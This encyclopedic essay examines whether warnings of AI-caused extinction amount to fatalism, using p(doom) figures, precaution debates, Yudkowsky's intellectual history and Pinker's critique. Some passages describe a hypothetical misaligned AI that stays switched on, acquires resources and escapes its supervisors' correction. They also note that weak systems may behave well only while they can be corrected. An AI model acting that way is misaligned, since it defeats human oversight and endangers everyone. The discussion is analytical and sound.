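# The techno-optimist charge that AI doom talk is fatalism, and the replies to it

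## What techno-optimists mean when they call AI warnings fatalistic

For more than a decade, some computer scientists, philosophers and heads of technology companies have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently deprive people of a say in their own future. Philosophers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Many objections to the warnings are technical, but one concerns the people who issue them. Technology investors, libertarian economists and columnists who expect great things of AI hold that the warnings express a fatalistic outlook, and that a society that acts on them will miss out on cures, wealth and freedom. They usually call their opponents "doomers", which is mostly an insult. A neutral term is "risk advocate", meaning someone who argues that existential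 risk from AI deserves urgent action.

Risk advocates argue that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, without knowing how to control its goals. They say the companies train such systems rather than writing them line by line, and nobody has a reliable way to specify everything people want from a machine or to check that a trained system has the goals its makers intended. Getting a system to pursue what its makers or users intend is called the alignment problem. A system whose goals are slightly off would still achieve them better by staying switched on and acquiring resources, because both help with almost any goal. If it is also far more capable than its supervisors, they may be unable to correct it. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious. *The three main doctrines on the future of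 AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who both say that humans consist of, and live off, resources that such a system could use for something else.

### What a techno-optimist has to believe

The philosopher John Danaher gave a systematic account of the opposing outlook, techno-optimism, in 2022. He defines it as the view that technology plays a key part in making good outcomes prevail over bad ones. Anyone who holds this view needs a standard of good and bad, a reason to think that the good prevails or will prevail, and a reason to credit technology rather than law or luck. The claim that the good will prevail is the hardest to support, because people are bad at predicting how technologies will develop and what they will do. Danaher concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism are difficult to justify. He defends a modest form, which Thomson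 quotes in *How to be a techno-optimist*. It holds that "we have the power to create the right institutions" for producing and choosing technologies, and that acting on this belief with some caution makes a good outcome more likely.

One philosophical reply to Danaher is that his definition is too strict, because a person who expects technology to make the world much better is surely an optimist, whether or not she thinks that good will outweigh bad overall. On the alternative definition proposed in the reply, an optimist about a technology considers all its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and judges them favourable as a whole. By this test, someone who believes a technology has an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of exterminating humanity is a pessimist about it, even though she thinks a good result is likely.

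Both accounts complicate the charge of fatalism. Under the test by outcomes, a person can be a pessimist about one technology and an optimist about the rest, and many risk advocates describe themselves that way. In Danaher's modest version, the good outcome depends on what people do, so a risk advocate who wants better institutions before anyone builds superintelligence could accept it.

### Four claims under one word

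Strictly, fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. In debates about AI, people also use the word to mean pessimism, resignation or general gloom, and a critic who uses it may be making any of four claims.

In its plainest sense, the charge is that risk advocates think doom is inevitable. Readers can test this by checking whether risk advocates name measures that would help or say that nothing would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty, on the ground that avoiding extinction would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. There may be no hope of getting that coordination, but people who thought extinction certain would have little reason to propose a treaty.

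Another claim is that belief in AI doom comes from temperament, or from something like religion, and owes little to evidence. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that people in living memory have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to end civilisation, and none has. It finds the closest older parallel in the millenarian movements of Christian societies, whose followers awaited the Last Judgment. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from this pattern. That concession is important. A run of failed predictions is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but nobody could have a record of a correct extinction forecast, because no one would be left to write it down.

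Some critics attribute AI doom talk to commercial interest, while others attribute it to religious belief. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says that everyone with a doom story is "selling you something", and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the story. The commercial explanation competes with the religious one because it allows that people who warn of doom may not believe their own warnings. To support any of these explanations, a critic would have to show that temperament or commercial interest predicts belief in AI doom among people who know the same facts, or that risk advocates keep their estimates when the facts change. Even then, the critic would have explained why people hold the belief without showing whether it is true.

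Another charge is that doom talk does harm by making people give up, or by making governments restrict AI, so that benefits arrive late or never. A public that has given up does not usually press for regulation, so critics ought to say which effect they mean. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) opens with an example of giving up: why pay into a pension if the chance of everyone dying within a few years is above one in ten? Surveys and experiments can show whether people respond this way. The record of laws and permits can show whether fear delayed something, and someone then has to estimate the lives and money lost to the delay. Doom talk could do this damage even if its warnings are accurate.

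Finally, some critics say that AI warnings help cause the harm they describe, for instance by persuading governments that AI is a weapon worth racing for, or by filling AI training data with stories of murderous machines. Evidence for this would have to show how the warnings lead to harm. In the case of training data, it is easy to believe the first step, that models absorb what they read about AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similar, and cautions that the answers probably echo training data, including published polls of experts. But a model can repeat a poll without having learned to act out the catastrophe.

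Only the claim about inevitability concerns fatalism proper. A critic who loses on that one may still be right about cost.

### Warnings with an "if" in them

Someone who says "if you leave that oil on the flame, the kitchen will burn" thinks the fire can be prevented and wants the listener to turn off the gas. A fatalist thinks nobody can prevent it, so he says "the kitchen is going to burn" and sits down to wait.

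A little arithmetic makes the difference exact. Let X be some course of action, say building ever more capable AI with no regulation and no agreed slowdown. A person's overall probability of doom is then:

P(doom) = P(X) × P(doom given X) + P(not X) × P(doom given not X)

According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), Marcus Williams, who works at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the risk of extinction within three years was 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a slowdown would cut the risk to 10% and is as likely as not. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%. The gap between 70% and 10% is the part of the risk that people can remove by choosing differently. A strict fatalist believes that this gap is zero because nothing anyone could do would change the risk, even if they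 put that risk at only 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 95% but thinks a treaty would bring it down to 5% is therefore not a fatalist.

Groups of experts also give different risk estimates under different assumptions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the period 2025 to 2030. The experts put the probability of catastrophic outcomes above 10% for 18 of the risks assuming business as usual, but for only five assuming pragmatic mitigations. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, which is a low threshold in this debate, so the result has little bearing on extinction. It does suggest that experts who worry about AI expect precautions to work.

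The critics have a point about people who believe that a slowdown would save everyone but will never happen. These people's overall estimate of the risk is nearly as high as their estimate of the risk without a slowdown, and their outlook is hard to tell from fatalism in practice. Some accelerationists also believe that AI is coming whatever anyone does, though they expect the result to be good.

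### The spread of p(doom)

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and on rationalist internet forums, and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. The figures range from zero to near certainty, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Who | Figure | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
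| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity; less likely, he says, than an asteroid doing so |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | human extinction within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | by September 2025 | something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | July 2023 | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
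| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | about 50% | April 2023 | humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | October 2026 | human extinction, if someone builds superintelligence |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | September 2026 | human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

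The same person may give more than one estimate of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, said in June 2024 that he personally put the risk above 50%, but lowered it to 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Christiano's 50% includes futures in which humans survive but are not in control, and his estimate for extinction alone was about 20%. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the risk at zero in June 2024.

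Surveys give lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than the best-known risk advocates do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority with high estimates pulled the mean well above the typical answer. The audience at the public event, a discussion of AI risk at Harvard, had chosen to attend, and its median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. Forecasters disagree too. The Irish Times cites a study in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. It also cites a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of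 humanity by 2200. The later date and milder outcome explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher interviewed by The Irish Times, takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that "we are clueless" and that we can learn little about the world from them. She may well be right, but her objection is to false precision, and it applies to Andreessen's zero as much as to Williams's 70%. Someone who says 10% because she does not know what will happen is far from believing in fate.

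Most of these estimates are not fatalistic in the strict sense, because they leave a large chance of survival. Only the highest could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the risk above 95%, but the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the disaster conditional on someone building superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk at 99.9% or more, comes closest to fitting the charge among the well-known names. He argues that guaranteeing permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. This is fatalism about controlling a superintelligence once it exists. Whether he is also fatalistic about the future depends on whether he thinks people could decline to build one.

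### How often the charge comes up

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and revised the following September, makes a rough count possible. The study covers 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each summary into chains of reasoning, each consisting of a conclusion and the premises that lead to it. Two models did each job separately, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. The models also sorted premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. For example, one of LeCun's chains starts with the forecast that superintelligence will emerge gradually, adds the causal claim that gradual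 progress leaves time to build guardrails, and concludes that the catastrophic risks are manageable.

The procedure yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises they disagreed on. About two thirds of the root disagreements, those that did not depend on another disagreement, were over causal claims and forecasts, and 11% were over value judgements. The two sides also drew on a similar mix of premise types. This is mild evidence against the idea that risk advocates offer a mood in place of an argument. It is only mild because people can reason at length to defend a mood, and Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said and make no claim about why they said it.

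They also grouped the chains by causal story and counted speakers. The most common story among the optimists, given by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Four speakers argued that fear of doom causes harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns. One speaker compared doom talk to a new religion, one traced it to status anxiety among prominent men in science, and one objected that likening AI to nuclear weapons implies an unwarranted fatalism. The optimists' stories add up to 101 chains, so the argument about restrictions accounts for about 4% of them. Even that may be too high, because the grouping combines the complaint about lost progress with the complaint that doom talk distracts from present harms, which critics of the AI industry also make. No optimist argued that doom talk makes listeners give up or helps to cause the catastrophe. One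 pessimist did sound resigned, saying that survival would require shutting down the large clusters of chips on which AI runs and that the massive public outcry needed for that was unlikely to come.

The counts have two limitations. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked them against the models' summaries rather than the interviews. The podcast counts may also well understate how often critics make the charge in print, because a guest answering questions about the technology has less opportunity to say what he thinks is wrong with his opponents' thinking than someone writing a manifesto or an opinion column.

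## Precaution against trial and error, 1988 to 2014

Most of the arguments that critics now make against AI warnings are older than modern AI. Political scientists, journalists and philosophers developed them in disputes over pesticides, medicines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. They were arguing against the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should restrict a technology that may do serious harm until someone shows it to be safe enough.

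Versions of the precautionary principle differ a good deal. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, later in the decade, called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, without requiring that they be cost-effective, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity. A government could follow the Rio wording and still approve most inventions, but hardly anything would pass the Wingspread test if officials took it literally. The philosopher Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* sets out these differences carefully and rejects every version, though its examples and sharpest criticisms fit the strict wording best. People who warn that AI could cause extinction need only the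 Rio wording, because extinction is both serious and irreversible.

Critics of precaution argued that people learn what is harmful by using things, that restrictions have victims whom nobody counts, and that societies adapt to harms once they appear. They concluded that whoever wants to restrict a technology bears the burden of proof.

### Learning by use

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks often makes people safer than avoiding them does. When many people try a new product on a small scale, a few come to harm, and everyone else learns from it and changes the product or the way they use it. Wildavsky contrasted this with "trial without error", his name for the demand that inventors solve the problems a technology will create before they introduce it. A regulator who enforces that demand has to know in advance what people can learn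 only by using the technology. Trials also become more expensive, so people attempt fewer of them, and dangers that a new product would have removed remain.

Virginia Postrel, a former editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, extended the idea from hazards to whole societies in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She called her own outlook dynamism. A dynamist expects progress to come from countless experiments that nobody directs, and wants simple rules under which people can try things and criticise the results. Supporters of the opposing outlook, stasis, believe someone has to control the future. Postrel included among them both reactionaries, who want to restore a stable past, and technocrats, who accept change only if experts plan it. This explained an odd alliance of the time between the conservative politician Pat Buchanan and the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin, who opposed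 many of the same things.

Today's techno-optimists often sort the AI debate in the same way, classing people who warn about AI risk as technocrats. But Postrel's scheme classifies people by their attitude to change in general. It has no obvious place for someone who would restrict only one industry, and it offers no way to judge whether that industry is dangerous.

### Victims without names

A restriction can replace one danger with a larger one. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book for Reason, Walter Olson gives the example of needless airline precautions, which raise ticket prices and so lead more people to drive between cities. If a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may also switch to one they know much less about.

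Restrictions also cost money, and richer people live more safely. Olson quotes an estimate by the liability lawyer Peter Huber that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. On this reasoning, a rule that costs consumers $50 million per life saved probably kills more people than it saves, because consumers would have spent some of that money on better food, cars and doctors. The libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* presents the point as a test Wildavsky proposed, that every safety rule must save more people than it kills. The test is sensible, but the link between income and safety overstates how much income improves safety, since good health also makes it easier to earn money.

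The standard example of an unseen victim is a patient who dies waiting for a drug. Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, and a regulator wants two more years of trials. If the drug works, 10,000 people it would have saved die during the wait. Their families blame heart disease, and newspapers don't report them as victims of the delay. If the regulator instead approves a harmful drug, its victims can be identified and can sue. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to wait too long.

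Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the drug is harmful, that the extra trials would reveal this, and that otherwise it would kill D people before doctors noticed and stopped prescribing it. The delay saves lives on average only if:

0.1 × D > 0.9 × 10,000

D would have to exceed 90,000. Doctors would probably notice long before it got that high, so the regulator should approve the drug. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why techno-optimists object so strongly to delay.

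Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the most pessimistic of the risk advocates, found this argument persuasive. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, repeats a reader's figures for thalidomide, a sedative that caused about 10,000 birth defects worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where it never went on general sale. He asks how many Americans died because regulators were slow to approve the drugs that did not go wrong, and cites an estimate that delays kill at least four times as many people as screening saves. The estimate is second-hand, and one reader objected that it leaves out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never get past the regulator. Another thought it a mistake to generalize from medicines to technology as a whole.

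### Adaptation and the burden of proof

Wildavsky called the attempt to foresee and prevent dangers "anticipation". He usually preferred "resilience", the ability to recover from harm and come back stronger. Anticipation works when people know what is coming and what to do about it. When they do not, general resources such as wealth and knowledge are more useful, because they help people respond to whatever happens.

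The physicist David Deutsch gave this confidence a philosophical basis in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that if the laws of physics allow people to do something, the only thing that can stop them is not knowing how. He concludes that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, which he calls the principle of optimism. This does not mean that people will always succeed, because they may not find the knowledge in time. Deutsch rejects the precautionary principle as blind pessimism. He argues that nobody will foresee some dangers, and that a society that avoids everything not known to be safe will learn too little to deal with them.

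More turned the same ideas into a procedure for making decisions. He wrote the first version of his proactionary principle after his Extropy Institute held an online summit in 2004. The principle places the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions and requires them to count the opportunities lost. They must treat natural and technological risks alike and may restrict an activity only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable. Any restriction must be proportionate to the harm. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a later version, adds that decision-makers should set a date for reconsidering the decision. The economics site Econlib (2007) identified the underlying idea as opportunity cost, which treats forgone progress as no less real a loss than damage.

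Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, applied this idea to technology policy in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), and he credits *Searching for Safety* as his inspiration. Permissionless innovation means that people may try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. His model was the early commercial internet, where American entrepreneurs could start a business without asking a regulator first.

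The earlier steps do not settle who bears the burden of proof. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that people's answers depend on what they stand to gain or lose. A company that extracts fossil fuels benefits from acting early and does not bear all the harm from contamination, while people who depend on the local water have good reason to wait for more evidence. "Society learns from its mistakes" can mean that some people suffer for mistakes others make. More's rules require decision-makers to consider everyone affected, but they still start from the innovator's freedom.

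Wildavsky also encouraged explaining people's fears by their outlook. On 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he suggested in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to American Scientist, that the causes of rising alarm lay more "in us" than "out there". He later told the interviewer Michael Phillips, in *Aaron Wildavsky*, that people perceive dangers as members of institutions, and take or reject risks partly to support the social relations they favour. But in the classification of outlooks he developed with colleagues, the people who campaign against technological dangers are mostly egalitarians, who distrust large organisations, rather than fatalists, who see no point in campaigning.

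### Errors that nobody survives

Risk advocates usually reply that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. In the drug example, D stays small because doctors can stop prescribing the drug. If people build a superintelligence that they cannot correct or switch off, there is no equivalent step, and D could be all eight billion people alive. A 1% chance of that means 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. The formula that favoured approving the drug now favours a long delay, provided that the delay would reduce the risk.

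Wildavsky had seen this gap a decade before his book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that where the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In *Searching for Safety*, he still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A near-final draft of the principle (More, 2005) is less clear. It gives priority to irreversible harms over passing ones, but also to immediate threats over distant ones and to proven threats over hypothetical ones. In 2005, extinction by AI was irreversible, distant and hypothetical, and the list does not rank these criteria.

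Optimists answer that unrecoverable errors are rare, and that people have predicted them far too often. They also argue that if a tiny chance of extinction justified any delay, nobody could have built anything. A reader called Alex U made this objection in a 2008 comment on one of Yudkowsky's essays, imagining a tiny chance that the water wheel would lead to humanity's downfall. The objection is a good one against anyone who relies only on the size of the disaster. Carl Shulman, who later worked with Yudkowsky on AI risk, accepted in the same discussion that the probability matters. He wrote that asteroids also threaten extinction, and that if the risk from AI were low enough, it would make sense to neglect it and work on other dangers.

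Such errors have been rare among technologies in general, though only survivors can check that record. To apply it to AI, an optimist has to show that AI resembles earlier technologies, such as the water wheel, in the relevant respects.

Some optimists argue that a society may also be unable to recover from stagnation. Max More thought the risks of stagnation were at least as real as those of technological advance, and David Deutsch observes that past civilisations perished for lack of knowledge that would have saved them. This is a serious objection to a permanent halt, or to a society so cautious that it stops learning altogether. It is a weaker objection to delaying one technology, because people can still change their minds, although lives are lost in the meantime. As early as 2003, Nick Bostrom was weighing the lives lost to delay against the risk of extinction. Optimists reply that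 temporary restrictions tend to become permanent, and they often cite nuclear power.

A more promising answer is that AI will improve in stages, so engineers can learn from mistakes with weak systems and apply the lessons to stronger ones, much as Wildavsky recommended. People who warn about AI risk doubt that the lessons will carry over. A weak system may behave well because its supervisors can correct it, so its good behavior is little assurance that a system they can no longer correct will also behave well. The two sides could fully agree with Wildavsky about ordinary hazards and still disagree about whether lessons from weak AI systems apply to stronger ones.

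### Deutsch's optimism and forecasts of AI

Deutsch's admirers also use an argument he took from the philosopher Karl Popper. Nobody can predict a discovery in detail without already having made it. The future therefore depends on ideas that nobody can know yet, and anyone who claims to foresee it is prophesying. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's work, has used this argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI progress accelerates rapidly and may end in human extinction.

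Popper's argument counts against detailed timetables and equally against confident reassurance. If nobody can foresee future knowledge, nobody can foresee that researchers will learn to control a superintelligence before someone builds one. It is also possible to warn of a danger without predicting any discovery. "If you build this without knowing how to control it, you may die" is about the danger of acting in ignorance, and Deutsch himself considers ignorance the source of all evils.

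The same school holds that a real artificial general intelligence, one that could create new explanations as people do, would be a person. It argues that moral progress, like science, depends on better explanations, so a mind that surpassed people in understanding should also surpass them in morality. Such a mind would see why murder is wrong, and people who tried to imprison it would be making an enemy of a potential collaborator. Those who warn of AI risk answer that understanding why people object to murder is different from caring about it. A mind could have an excellent theory of human morality and use it only to predict what humans will do. Yudkowsky himself once held the more hopeful view that greater understanding would bring better morality.

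### How a technophile became a risk advocate

In the 1990s, people who expected technology to abolish ageing, scarcity and perhaps death met on the extropians' email list. They were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and their leading philosopher was More. Yudkowsky joined them young. At nine, he had read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. According to a New Statesman profile (2025), he learned of transhumanism from a book by Ed Regis and of the Singularity from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge used the term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and the future becomes unpredictable.

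Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that "sooner or later, some generation will face the choice between Singularity and extinction," and he wanted to reach that point quickly. He thought that trying to control the Singularity would only make things worse. His opponent, who hoped that transhumanists could get there first and command the future, warned him against defeatism. So Yudkowsky faced something close to the charge of fatalism while he was still an accelerationist.

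In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that someone would otherwise destroy humanity with nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He expected governments to interfere, and said supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade any regulations that passed. He also considered moving the project to Australia or China if American laws became too inconvenient. In a message to the extropians a year later, Yudkowsky (2001) said that stopping the world's 150,000 deaths a day was one of his main moral reasons. This was the simplest form of the cost-of-delay argument, which techno-optimists now accuse him of ignoring more often than they accuse anyone else.

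By then his certainty had started to weaken. In 1998 he had written in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that superintelligent beings "will be ethical". In the 2001 message he accepted that making one friendly might take extra work, and the same year he wrote a long technical proposal for doing so. But he did not slow down. His first doubt about technology had come in 1997 or 1998, when he heard fellow enthusiasts claim that defence against nanotechnology would be easy. He realised that everyone could die, and concluded that AI was even more urgent.

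Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the decisive change in his thinking to late 2002, when he looked back at his AI designs of 1997 and asked what they would have done. He concluded that they would have killed him. He reasoned that very few of the goals a powerful AI might end up pursuing are good for people, and that a designer who does not understand the problem is unlikely to hit one of them by luck. When he said this to other would-be builders, they answered that he could not be certain they would fail. He compared this to asking how anyone could be sure they would not win the lottery. He decided that the only safe rule in his former state of ignorance would have been "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

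That is almost the strict precautionary principle, which he had grown up despising. He adopted it for one technology and kept most of his old opinions about other technologies. In *Raised in Technophilia* he still holds that his younger self was broadly right about the people who had opposed vaccines, anaesthetics and steam engines. He now regards everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as obsolete, so the early texts are evidence only of where he started.

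His history makes it hard to explain his warnings as dislike of technology. Temperament is harder to rule out, because in 1998 he already expected either salvation or extinction within a few decades. A sceptic could say that he kept the same story and changed AI's role in it. Even if that were true, his argument about designers who do not understand what they are building would need an answer.

For years, Yudkowsky's response was to look for a better design. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, proposed research on friendly AI and expressed doubt that anyone could enforce a restrictive treaty. In a comment on the 2008 essay, the AI researcher Shane Legg argued that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving that problem first would probably lose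 to a group that did not. Yudkowsky replied that researchers could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals. Two years later, Legg co-founded DeepMind, which aimed to build artificial general intelligence.

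## The first quarrels over AI doom, 2014 to 2022

Until 2014, hardly anyone outside a few mailing lists, blogs and philosophy departments argued about superintelligence. That summer Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller. He argued at length that people might be unable to control a superintelligence, and urged researchers to solve that problem before anyone knew how to build one. Elon Musk recommended the book in August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

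Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, but he spent much of the book on remedies, such as ways to confine a superintelligence or give it acceptable goals. The first public campaign was milder. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that called for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but not for a slowdown. Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed it, and Musk gave $10 million for the research.

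Many experts thought the alarm was premature. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They pointed out that three quarters of his respondents expected it eventually, and that Bostrom had never claimed it was close.

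### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used to give an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst obstacle to innovation. The original Luddites were English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. For 2015, ITIF (2015) nominated ten candidates, including campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, states that banned red-light cameras, and "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. The alarmists won with 27% of the public vote, ITIF (2016) announced the following January.

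Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, did not think Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite. He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk, including research on safety. But he argued that their frightening scenarios would alarm politicians and the public, who would then support less research and adopt AI more slowly, and that the country would lose productivity, jobs and higher wages. He described the purpose of the award as a whole in harsher terms. When ITIF (2015) announced the nominees, he said it was meant to show how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology can stifle progress".

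Gizmodo thought that seven of the award's ten nominations made sense but objected to the label "neo-Luddite" for people who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* recalled that the main winners for 2014 were the states that had stopped Tesla, Musk's company, from selling its cars directly to customers. A year later, Musk himself was called a Luddite.

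Russell answered in articles and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought it odd to define "Luddite" so that it covered Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky, Musk and Bill Gates, who had done as much as anyone to advance technology. He also denied that people who discuss the risks of AI must be overlooking its benefits. He argued that nobody would build AI if it had no benefits, and that people will not get those benefits if engineers fail to deal with the risks. His example was nuclear power, which grew far less than its supporters had hoped after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Techno-optimists draw the opposite lesson from Three Mile Island, where the accident itself killed nobody, and say that public fear did more damage than the reactor.

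ITIF predicted that warnings about AI would slow investment, but spending on AI grew enormously in the years after the award. It might have grown even faster without the warnings, but they also brought in some of the money. Ten days before ITIF published its nominations, Musk and others had announced OpenAI, which they founded partly because they feared what a careless developer might do.

### Pinker on the harm done by expecting doom

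Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, developed the complaint about the effects of doom talk much further in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which defends the idea that life has improved and can go on improving. In an essay adapted from the book, Pinker argues that false alarms can be disastrous, rather than merely leading to needless precautions. Fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons, for example, helped to justify the invasion of 2003. He adds that people can worry about only so much, and he thinks the greatest danger is that they will become resigned.

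He reasons that people judge a disaster likely if they can easily imagine it, so each new scenario raises their estimate that something will destroy civilisation. Once they think that "humanity is screwed", they see no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments to change their nuclear policies. By this reasoning, a false warning about AI could make real dangers like nuclear war or severe climate change more likely, because people would stop working to prevent them.

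Pinker's main evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook is so bleak that people should focus on themselves and their loved ones. He adds that a quarter of Australian children reportedly expect the world to end before they grow old, and that between a quarter and a third of Americans expect it to end in their lifetime.

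The survey supports Pinker's argument less than he suggests. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran it, also asked people whether humanity needed to transform its worldview and way of life to create a better future. Almost 80% of the whole sample agreed, while about half agreed with the statement Pinker quotes. Many respondents must have agreed with both, so wanting to protect one's family does not rule out wanting to change the world. A single survey also cannot show that doom talk caused the gloom, because gloomy people may be more likely to believe in doom.

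*Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Pinker gives no way to weigh the harm done by worry against the harm of a catastrophe that worry might prevent. Pinker also says that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real, so his case depends on his view that the risk from AI is not real. He bases that view mainly on his claim that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate.

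The most hostile reply came from Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, Torres calls the phrase "drumbeat of doom" misleading and accuses Pinker of misquoting sources and cherry-picking data. Researchers on existential risk had themselves warned against fatalism. Torres quotes an early paper in which Bostrom says the purpose is "not to wallow in gloom and doom" but to see what could go wrong and improve the odds. Torres had also written about a danger very close to the one Pinker feared, the "anthropocebo effect". This is Jennifer Jacquet's name for a pessimism that makes people accept human destructiveness as inevitable and so makes the damage worse.

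Some of the dispute was about what other people believed. Pinker had quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that stay up"; they just call it "building bridges". Pinker took this to mean that safety is already part of engineering, but Russell meant that AI researchers ought to treat safety that way and did not yet do so. When Torres collected such complaints in an article for Salon, the biologist Jerry Coyne published Pinker's reply on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Coyne's introduction to the post, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), describes most of the alleged errors as quotations that did not reflect their authors' views, and the quarrel over AI as a difference of opinion. Coyne was unimpressed by the complaints, but the misreading of Russell matters to readers who want to know what experts think about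 AI.

### The record of failed prophecies

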